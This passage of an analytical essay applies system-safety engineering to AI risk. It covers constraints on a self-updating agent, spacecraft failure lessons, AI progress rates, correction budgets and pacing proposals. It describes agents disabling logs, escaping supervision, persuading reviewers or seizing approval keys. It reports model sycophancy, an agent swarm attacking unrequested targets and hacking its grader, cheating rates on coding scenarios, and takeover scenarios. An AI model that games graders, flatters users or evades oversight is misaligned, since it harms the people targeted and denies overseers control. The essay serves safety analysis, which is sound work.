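The agent might turn off its logs because they slow it down and no test checks for them, because an attacker hid an instruction in a document it read, or because it is trying to escape supervision. One constraint covers all three cases, so the company doesn't need to know which is most likely.

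A late rollback is a matter of arithmetic. The team is in time only if

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{restore}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, question whether a 30-minute monitoring delay is short enough for agents that act quickly. If a team then needs 20 minutes to decide how to respond and 10 to restore the old version, an agent that installs an update every five minutes will have installed about a dozen by then.

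The analysis leads to at least four constraints:

- The agent may propose an update but can't approve it. Approval requires a key that no system within the agent's reach contains.
- An update can't alter the tests, logs or rollback mechanism that people use to judge it.
- Installation waits for independent checks and stops if an alarm sounds.
- The last approved version stays where the agent can't delete it, and people can restore it before a bad update does lasting harm.

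The first constraint removes the agent's power to approve its own updates, following the rule that eliminating a hazard comes first. However, urgent repairs must then wait for a person. Some of the risk also moves to that person, who may read the agent's explanation and only confirm that the code matches it. Carlucci and colleagues call this "rationale-anchored review" and think it can affect even careful reviewers. A fifth constraint might therefore require reviewers to examine the code before they see the explanation.

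Finding these constraints did not require an accident, so the fourth premise is false as stated. That does not show the constraints would hold. The same list would apply to a clumsy agent and a superintelligent one, but the superintelligent one might persuade the reviewer or gain access to the key.

### What first flights depended on

The Moon landing of July 1969 is probably the most famous first-time success in engineering, but only its last part was new. Uncrewed probes had already landed on the Moon, and astronauts had practised meeting and docking in orbit on the Gemini flights. Apollo 8 had carried people round the Moon, Apollo 9 had tested the lander near the Earth, and Apollo 10 had taken it to within about 15 kilometres of the lunar surface. A failure on any of the crewed flights could have killed the astronauts, but the engineers on the ground would still have been alive to investigate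 the cause.

In 1967, a fire during a ground test of Apollo 1 killed three astronauts. NASA then set up an extensive system safety programme, much of it modelled on the Air Force's. Smaller accidents with rocket fuels had begun decades earlier. *An extended rocket alignment analogy* describes how experimenters in the 1920s and 1930s used chemical theory to guide their search for fuels, and sometimes lost fingers when the chemicals they tried exploded.

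Apollo shows that a complicated system can work the first time if engineers have already tried most of its parts and know what remains untested. Leveson's *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* describes five missions in which engineers overlooked something.

| Mission | What went wrong | What the tests missed |
|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5, 1996 | Software from Ariane 4 could not store the new rocket's higher sideways speed, and both guidance computers shut down | Simulations used Ariane 4's flight path |
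| SOHO, 1998 | Mistakes in new ground commands and in the recovery cut off contact for four months | The simulator lacked changes already made to the spacecraft's software |
| Titan/Milstar, 1999 | An engineer entered a wrong constant, and the satellite ended up in a useless orbit | Tests used default values in place of the real ones |
| Mars Climate Orbiter, 1999 | Ground software used English units for thruster data, and the craft flew too low | The answer that engineers worked out by hand for comparison had the same error |
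| Mars Polar Lander, 1999 | Software probably mistook the jolt of the unfolding legs for touchdown and cut the engines 40 metres up | Nobody tested the touchdown software with the lander in its flight configuration |

Ariane 5's backup computer didn't help, because it ran the same software and shut down for the same reason. The function that caused the shutdown had no use on the new rocket. Engineers had kept it for "commonality" with Ariane 4, where the software had worked well. Leveson concludes that safe use in one setting provides no information about safety in another. That is too strong if the settings are similar, but someone could have looked up that Ariane 5 built up sideways speed five times faster than Ariane 4.

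There was also a warning before the Titan launch. The software reported that the rocket was not turning, although it was turning with the Earth as it sat on the launch pad. One engineer noticed, left a voicemail and sent an email, but nobody was responsible for following up.

Engineers understood gravity, rockets and the software well enough to have prevented most or all of these losses, and they could have run a more realistic test for Ariane 5 and Titan. But Leveson warns that after an accident it is always easy to find a test that would have caught the error. Her cases are all losses, so we can't use them to estimate how often first flights succeed. But they show that capable organisations can fail to apply the right methods even when they have them, often because earlier successes have made them complacent.

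### Can hazard analysis work on something nobody understands?

Yudkowsky and Soares use space probes to argue the opposite case. They think success on the first try takes a strong predictive theory. Rocket scientists have such a theory even for places no one has visited, and they still lose probes, as Adler notes in a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. AI developers have no such theory. They grow an AI by adjusting trillions of numbers until it performs well, and they can't specify the goals that result. A space agency that loses a probe can also pay for another.

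Soares made a related comparison in *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team* (2017). He had the impression that the worst software errors in space happen when a normally reliable part gives a wrong but plausible answer at a bad moment. This fairly describes the Mars Climate Orbiter failure. He expected advanced AI to have many interacting parts and to be vulnerable to the same kind of error. In a later comment on the list, he described a worse situation in which developers catch glimpses of an AI planning to kill everyone but have no idea how to change its mind.

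An introduction to the list calls for AI developers to work more like NASA, so this camp does not reject advance safety engineering. It argues that such engineering requires knowledge AI developers lack.

System-safety engineers have reason to agree with much of this. In STPA, a constraint is only as good as the analyst's model of what the controlled system can do. Someone in 1850 who wanted to stop a prisoner from contacting accomplices would have thought to block letters, visitors and signals from the window, but not radio. A superintelligent AI might likewise have options that no analyst has thought of.

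Constraints differ in how much they depend on a list of known threats. A guard who reads a prisoner's letters blocks one known channel, while a cell with solid iron walls would block most radio signals even if its builders had never heard of radio. This favours broad constraints, such as not connecting an AI to a system at all, over rules against particular kinds of misuse. But broad constraints also make an AI less useful, and people would still have to decide whether to act on what it tells them.

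The history of system safety also counts against the idea that engineers can do without failures. The Atlas explosions led to the discipline, and NASA adopted it after the Apollo 1 fire. The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme concentrates on one hazard, a submarine's inability to stop flooding and recover from it. By 2020 the Navy had not lost a single submarine in the programme, which is excellent evidence for prevention. But the Navy set up SUBSAFE only after the *Thresher* sank in 1963, when it had been losing a submarine every two or three years in peacetime.

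Leveson accepts this for new technologies. Fly-fix-fly was common in aviation before anyone understood aerodynamics, and she writes that before much science exists, "the only way to learn is through experimentation." Engineers can experiment with wind tunnels and test pilots without putting the public at risk. This works because a wind tunnel lets them study a wing without crashing an aircraft, but AI researchers do not yet have an equally trustworthy way to study what a much more capable AI would want.

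Engineers operate machines they only partly understand. Dulac and colleagues report that the Space Shuttle had more than 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it or remove its last backup, and that at any time NASA had granted over 3,000 waivers that let it fly with unresolved problems. Foam had been breaking off the fuel tank for two decades, and no one fully understood why. Because the shuttle had survived the damage so many times, NASA treated the foam as tolerable. In 2003 a piece of foam damaged *Columbia*'s wing, and all seven crew members died during re-entry.

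### What safety engineers have said about AI

In 2019 Leveson called AI "unassurable" and wanted it kept out of the systems that control nuclear weapons, along with any software that simpler hardware could replace. She did not think better analysis would make AI trustworthy enough in the foreseeable future.

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, by the dependable-computing specialists Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), applies the classical principles to AI more generally and concludes that testing alone is not enough to assure it. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied STPA, one of the newer methods, to a published sketch of how a developer might argue that it could control an untrusted AI. He found that STPA can identify causes of hazards that a less structured analysis may miss. He also noted that none of the leading AI companies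 described a structured way of finding hazards in any detail. In an April 2026 talk listed by SEI Webcasts (2026), Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute recommended STPA for systems that include AI.

The fullest attempt so far is the 2026 study by Carlucci and colleagues. They examined a typical AI company that lets a coding agent work on its own software, and reconstructed the safeguards from public documents. They did not use fault trees or failure modes analysis, because people could lose control gradually without any part failing. They also rejected numerical risk estimates, because there is no record of catastrophes to calculate them from.

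They found that the published rules name someone who can temporarily widen an agent's use before an audit, but no one who can narrow it in the same way. Someone inside a company may well have that power, but outsiders can't check. They also found that a command to shut down an agent can be correct and still come too late, because the alert sat in a queue or the decision took too long.

They also describe how good safeguards could decay. Staff grant exceptions one at a time, drop alarms that never seem to catch anything and review more code with the same number of people. Each change is reasonable, but they all weaken the safeguards. A new model can weaken them overnight, because the monitoring was set up for the old one. And as an agent writes more of the company's tests, people come to judge its later work by its own habits.

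Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that different analysts would probably identify different hazards, and that without data from inside a company they could not confirm that any of theirs occur in practice. Their account of decay uses the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, which assumes that people and systems do their best in imperfect conditions. The method would not apply to an agent that deliberately worked against its safeguards, which is the case that worries Yudkowsky most.

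*Engineering a Safer World*, a published talk from a 2026 AI safety conference named after Leveson's book, drew a more hopeful lesson from the field. It argued that no disaster has a single root cause, and that even human extinction would follow failures in many processes that could have prevented it. If so, people could intervene at several points before the decisive moment. But they would have to recognise those failures as serious while the system still appeared to be working.

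### Which parts survive a single try?

| Part of the discipline | If the first decisive failure is final |
|---|---|
| Listing losses and hazards in advance | Still works, but nobody can correct an omission afterwards |
| Removing a hazard from the design | Works best, because it depends least on predicting what the AI will do |
| Barriers, separate approval and isolation | Work only if the AI can't break, bypass or talk its way through them |
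| Monitoring and shutdown | Work only while people can notice trouble and act before the AI does lasting harm |
| Estimating how often safeguards fail | Largely fails, because experience comes from less capable AIs |
| Lifeboats and emergency plans | Help with local disasters, but not with one that leaves nowhere to escape to |
| Accident investigation and redesign | Fails for the decisive accident, but still works for earlier ones |

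The first four rows refute the claim that safety engineering works *only* by learning from failures. A weaker version of the premise remains and is harder to answer: engineers can make a system safe before its first use only to the extent that they understand it, and they have usually gained that understanding from experiments and accidents. Engineers understand the permissions, keys and network connections around an AI far better than the AI itself, so they should use these controls for as much of the safety as they can and rely as little as possible on the AI's goals.

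A plan to detect a misaligned AI and switch it off before it escapes would, like a box, have to work the first time. Adler raises this objection but is torn about how much it proves. Engineers can at least test a switch many times beforehand, with people and weaker AIs trying to defeat it, and they can understand it much better than a mind. Those tests become less convincing the further the AI's abilities exceed those of everyone who took part in them.

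If a hazard analysis finds a constraint that nobody knows how to enforce, the only way left to eliminate the hazard is not to run the system. The Air Force eventually gave up a type of missile that was too dangerous to keep and too expensive to repair, but only after four of the missiles had exploded.

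## Can corrections keep pace with AI progress?

AI companies keep building more capable models, so safety now depends heavily on whether they can correct one model's faults before a much stronger model arrives. To do that, people have to survive a failure, notice it, find its cause and have time to repair it, and the next system has to be similar enough for the repair to work. Time is the easiest of these conditions to quantify.

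### How fast is AI improving?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by a model's "time horizon". This is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Most of the tasks involve software. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours by late 2026. In January, METR (2026) had estimated a doubling time of 131 days (4.3 months) for models released since 2023. The pace has probably increased since then, although METR has also changed the tasks.

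The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of a model whose horizon could lie between 5 and 66 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. At the current pace, an error of that size equals about four months of progress.

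A bigger worry is that the tasks may not represent real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do inside companies. He adds that from June to October, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than the chart would predict.

OpenAI's figures support Naam on the level of ability. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, its agents succeeded in October on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so their horizon in the company's everyday research was around three hours, far below 27. The figures are less favourable to him on growth. Success on those tasks had doubled from 23% in March, and success on four-to-eight-hour tasks had risen from 13% to 35%. In both months, the success rate was about ten percentage points lower for tasks twice as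 long, and over the seven months it rose by about 22 points at each length. That rise is equivalent to the horizon doubling roughly twice, or once every three and a half months. This is a crude estimate from two categories of task, but it suggests that AI is improving at real research about as fast as on METR's tests, at least where a 50% success rate is good enough.

Models are also weaker at judgement than at programming. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Correcting an unfamiliar failure requires someone to work out how to test for it. If AI speeds up the programming that makes models stronger but does little to help design tests, corrections will fall behind AI progress.

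Anthropic's results are more encouraging. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment that tested Anthropic's model Claude on difficult moments in real research sessions, when someone had to choose what to do next. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

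Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company based this estimate on ratings from its own models, which is a reason for caution.

METR has since made a more independent assessment, for which its researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October with access to internal data and staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI use. They saw no sign of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, but they had changed their minds about this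 several times and were not confident.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Still, the result is unlikely to be wishful thinking, because METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

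If the trend continues, it could lead to a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which AIs improve themselves through better algorithms and training methods, without needing new chips. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) collects some recent opinions. Daniel Kokotajlo now expects the explosion in 2027. Ajeya Cotra of METR says some of the evidence, taken naively, implies extreme superintelligence within a year. Even Christiano, who made the best-known case for a slow takeoff, sees a "reasonable chance" that within six months AI will cause the overthrow of a government or a disaster that kills very large numbers of people.

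Mother Jones reports that most people in AI safety still expect such extreme risks to be a few years away. Epoch AI's finding that progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, is also a reason to doubt the fastest forecasts. Research also involves choosing questions and interpreting unclear evidence, and progress on those tasks may not have accelerated as much.

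### A budget for corrections

We can turn these speeds into a rough budget. Let $D$ be the doubling time of some measure of ability, $G$ the factor by which it grows, and $L$ the length of one correction cycle, from the first sign of a fault to a tested repair. The number of cycles that fit into the period, one after another, is

$$N = \frac{D \times \log_2 G}{L}$$

If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a tenfold rise takes $3.6 \times 3.32$, or about 12 months. The table compares this pace with the seven-month doubling time that The Next Web gives for earlier years, and with a pace twice as fast as today's.

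| Doubling time | Time for a tenfold rise | Complete one-month cycles | Complete six-month cycles | Complete 18-month inquiries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 23 months | 23 | 3 | 1 |
| 3.6 months | 12 months | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| 1.8 months | 6 months | 6 | 1 | 0 |

The cycle lengths are assumptions. A month might be enough to adjust a model's training and test the result, and six months to develop a new training method for a persistent fault. Eighteen months is slightly shorter than the review of the Boeing 737 MAX. Companies can work on many faults at once, so the limit on cycles applies only to successive attempts at the same fault, where each attempt depends on what the company learned from the last one.

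AI can shorten the correction cycles too, but perhaps not by much. Suppose a six-month cycle consists of two months of programming and four months of watching how people use the model and deciding what to do. If AI makes the programming ten times faster, the cycle still takes 4.2 months, and only two full cycles fit in 12 months.

Accelerating progress would also leave less time for corrections. If each doubling took 20% less time than the one before, the first tenfold rise would take about nine months, the second four and a half, and the third two. A six-month correction cycle would not fit within the second or third.

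However, a time horizon doesn't measure danger. A model that can do a month of accounting on its own may be harmless, while one with a much shorter horizon may be able to carry out a serious cyberattack. A tenfold rise in time horizon might bring no new threat, or the next doubling might bring the first critical try. We can use the budget to estimate how many lessons people could learn during a given amount of progress, but not how many they need.

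### One fault, from release to repair

In April 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because it made the model too agreeable. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the episode, which gives some idea of how long a real correction takes.

OpenAI released the update to users on 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered people, reinforced their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the instructions that the model receives before each conversation, which reduced the problem. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

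On 2 May OpenAI explained that it had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on its own, including one that rewarded the model for "thumbs-up" ratings from users. The company believed that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. This is close to Wentworth's objection to training on human ratings, since people often give high marks to answers that please them.

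OpenAI could have caught the fault before release. Some of its expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the automatic tests looked good, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and OpenAI went ahead. None of the tests used to approve the release measured flattery. Afterwards OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery, let some users try new versions early, and allow concerns about a model's behaviour to block a release even when the measurements looked good.

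This took eight days from release to published explanation, but OpenAI had mostly just gone back to an older model. When the company launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it reported that flattering replies had fallen from 14.5% to below 6% on prompts designed to provoke them. A partial repair therefore took about 15 weeks, long enough for time horizons to almost double at today's pace.

This fault was also easy to correct. Anyone who read the replies could see the flattery, and millions of people were reading them. The old version was ready to use, and the chatbot's praise for bad ideas didn't stop its makers from switching it off.

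In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. They also tried to hack the program that was grading their work. The damage was small, and METR published an investigation in August. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm that was more capable but no worse aligned could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, or network of hijacked computers, perhaps doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Time horizons would double about two or three times in that period. If Amodei is right, people may have only a few months to prevent a version of this failure that they could not undo by restoring an earlier model.

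The incident did lead to more work on safety. OpenAI reports that its documented human effort on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, with much of the growth after the incident. Time horizons rose more than fourfold in the same eight months. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that safety researchers will need a lot of help from AI to keep up.

### Do repairs carry over to new situations?

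A fast correction is of little use if it works only in the situation that revealed the fault. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether corrections to older Claude models carry over to other situations. After they trained a model to give people good advice about ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour fell to about zero on a test that put it in fictional dilemmas, although advising someone else is quite a different task. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why, also helped, as did training on stories about AIs that behave well.

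Kutasov and colleagues also tried the more obvious repair of training the model on cases like those in the test. Its test scores improved, but its behaviour in separate audits did not. This is a problem when corrections must be made quickly, because the quickest response to a fault is to train on examples of it. The model will then pass the test that revealed the fault, but may behave as badly as before in other situations.

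Jack Lindsey of Anthropic is less optimistic about such training in general. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), he writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that only some kinds of training carry over. They tested whether it carries over between situations, and a repair that does may still not carry over to a more powerful model.

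Extra correction cycles help only to the extent that developers can tell a lasting repair from a superficial one. Suppose each attempted repair has a 30% chance of lasting. If good audits reveal which repairs have failed, two attempts give a 51% chance of at least one success, and twelve give almost 99%. If every repair looks successful, developers will stop after the first, and their chance stays at 30% however much time they have. The 30% is invented, but the comparison shows why an audit that nobody has used in training may help more than another few months.

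Known faults can also last for years. Anthropic found Claude 3.7 cheating on programming tasks before releasing it in early 2025. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares how often AI agents cheat in 25 scenarios.

| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
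| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

OpenAI's low rate is good evidence that developers can greatly reduce this fault, at least in scenarios like Gray Swan's. But the fix has not spread through the industry, and the cheating rates of two of Google's own models differ by a factor of nearly eight. Even at a rate of 0.8%, a model would cheat in about 8,000 of every million runs. The risk to everyone else depends on which models people use, and those may be the cheap ones near the bottom of the table.

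### How much time would pacing buy?

If corrections are too slow, another option is to slow AI progress. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took up the idea in September. He argued that a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own. Studying their alignment then would have been like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. He thought that models had become a rich source of evidence by 2026, and that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. This contradicts the single-shot argument's third premise, because he considers experiments on present systems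 the best use of the extra time.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined possible legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Developers would have to wait before using a new frontier model to help build more advanced ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic would begin with 14.

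A 60-to-90-day wait gives developers time for two or three one-month cycles with each new model before that model can influence its successor, but it is too short for a six-month cycle. If a tenfold rise involved four generations of models, the waits would total 8 to 12 months, enough for one or two more six-month cycles.

That is the most such a rule could add, because research would continue during the wait with the help of older models. Suppose the new model would make research $x$ times as fast as the old one does. A wait of $w$ days then delays later progress by only

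$$\text{delay} = w\left(1-\frac{1}{x}\right)$$

If the new model would speed up research by 25%, a 90-day wait delays progress by 18 days. If it would double the speed, the wait delays progress by 45 days. The rule therefore slows development most when a new model is a large advance, which is also when people most need the time.

A 90-day rule would also give developers time to look for misalignment in a model before it helps build its successor, which might inherit its faults. Anthropic has warned that under full recursive self-improvement, rare cases of misalignment could compound, "growing more frequent but less understood", as The Decoder quotes it. Developers would have the full 90 days to look for such faults even if the rule delayed overall progress by much less.

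Anthropic's 14 days would be long enough to deal with another fault like GPT-4o's. But users exposed the GPT-4o fault within a weekend, and far fewer people would be looking for problems in a model that only Anthropic's employees can use.

The company has also put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The Straits Times reports that the delay helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. So even a short delay can be useful when people know what to look for and can confirm that they have fixed it. Both are harder when the flaw is in a model's aims, because it is less clear what to look for and more difficult to confirm a fix.

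Some critics think the plan is too weak. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports many of the proposals but doubts that the required risk reports and audits would be effective, because a company could satisfy the rules without taking them seriously. He also objects that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to race. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build such AI first.

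Governments may not want to slow down. Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's September call on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and that Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook". If only some developers slow down, the time they gain lasts until one of the others catches up. Romero thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are well ahead of everyone else, so an agreement between the two could still provide a useful amount of time.

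It is also unclear what a speed limit should measure. OpenAI has proposed using perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz welcomes the proposal but notes that the score doesn't reflect anything a model learns after the first stage of training. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, so a limit based on perplexity would have missed almost all of the nearly three years of progress between them. According to Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism*, Barak had expected people to get many chances at AI safety but now thinks they will quickly lose control on the current path. Barak wants to keep improving alignment and monitoring step by step, which would require a cap on the rate of progress, but he does not know a good way to set one.

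Amodei's outline also includes safety thresholds that companies would have to meet before advancing. A threshold has an advantage over a fixed wait, because a 90-day wait ends on day 90 whether or not anyone has repaired the fault. But a threshold requires tests that a model can't pass after only a superficial repair, and a developer willing to wait as long as the repair takes.
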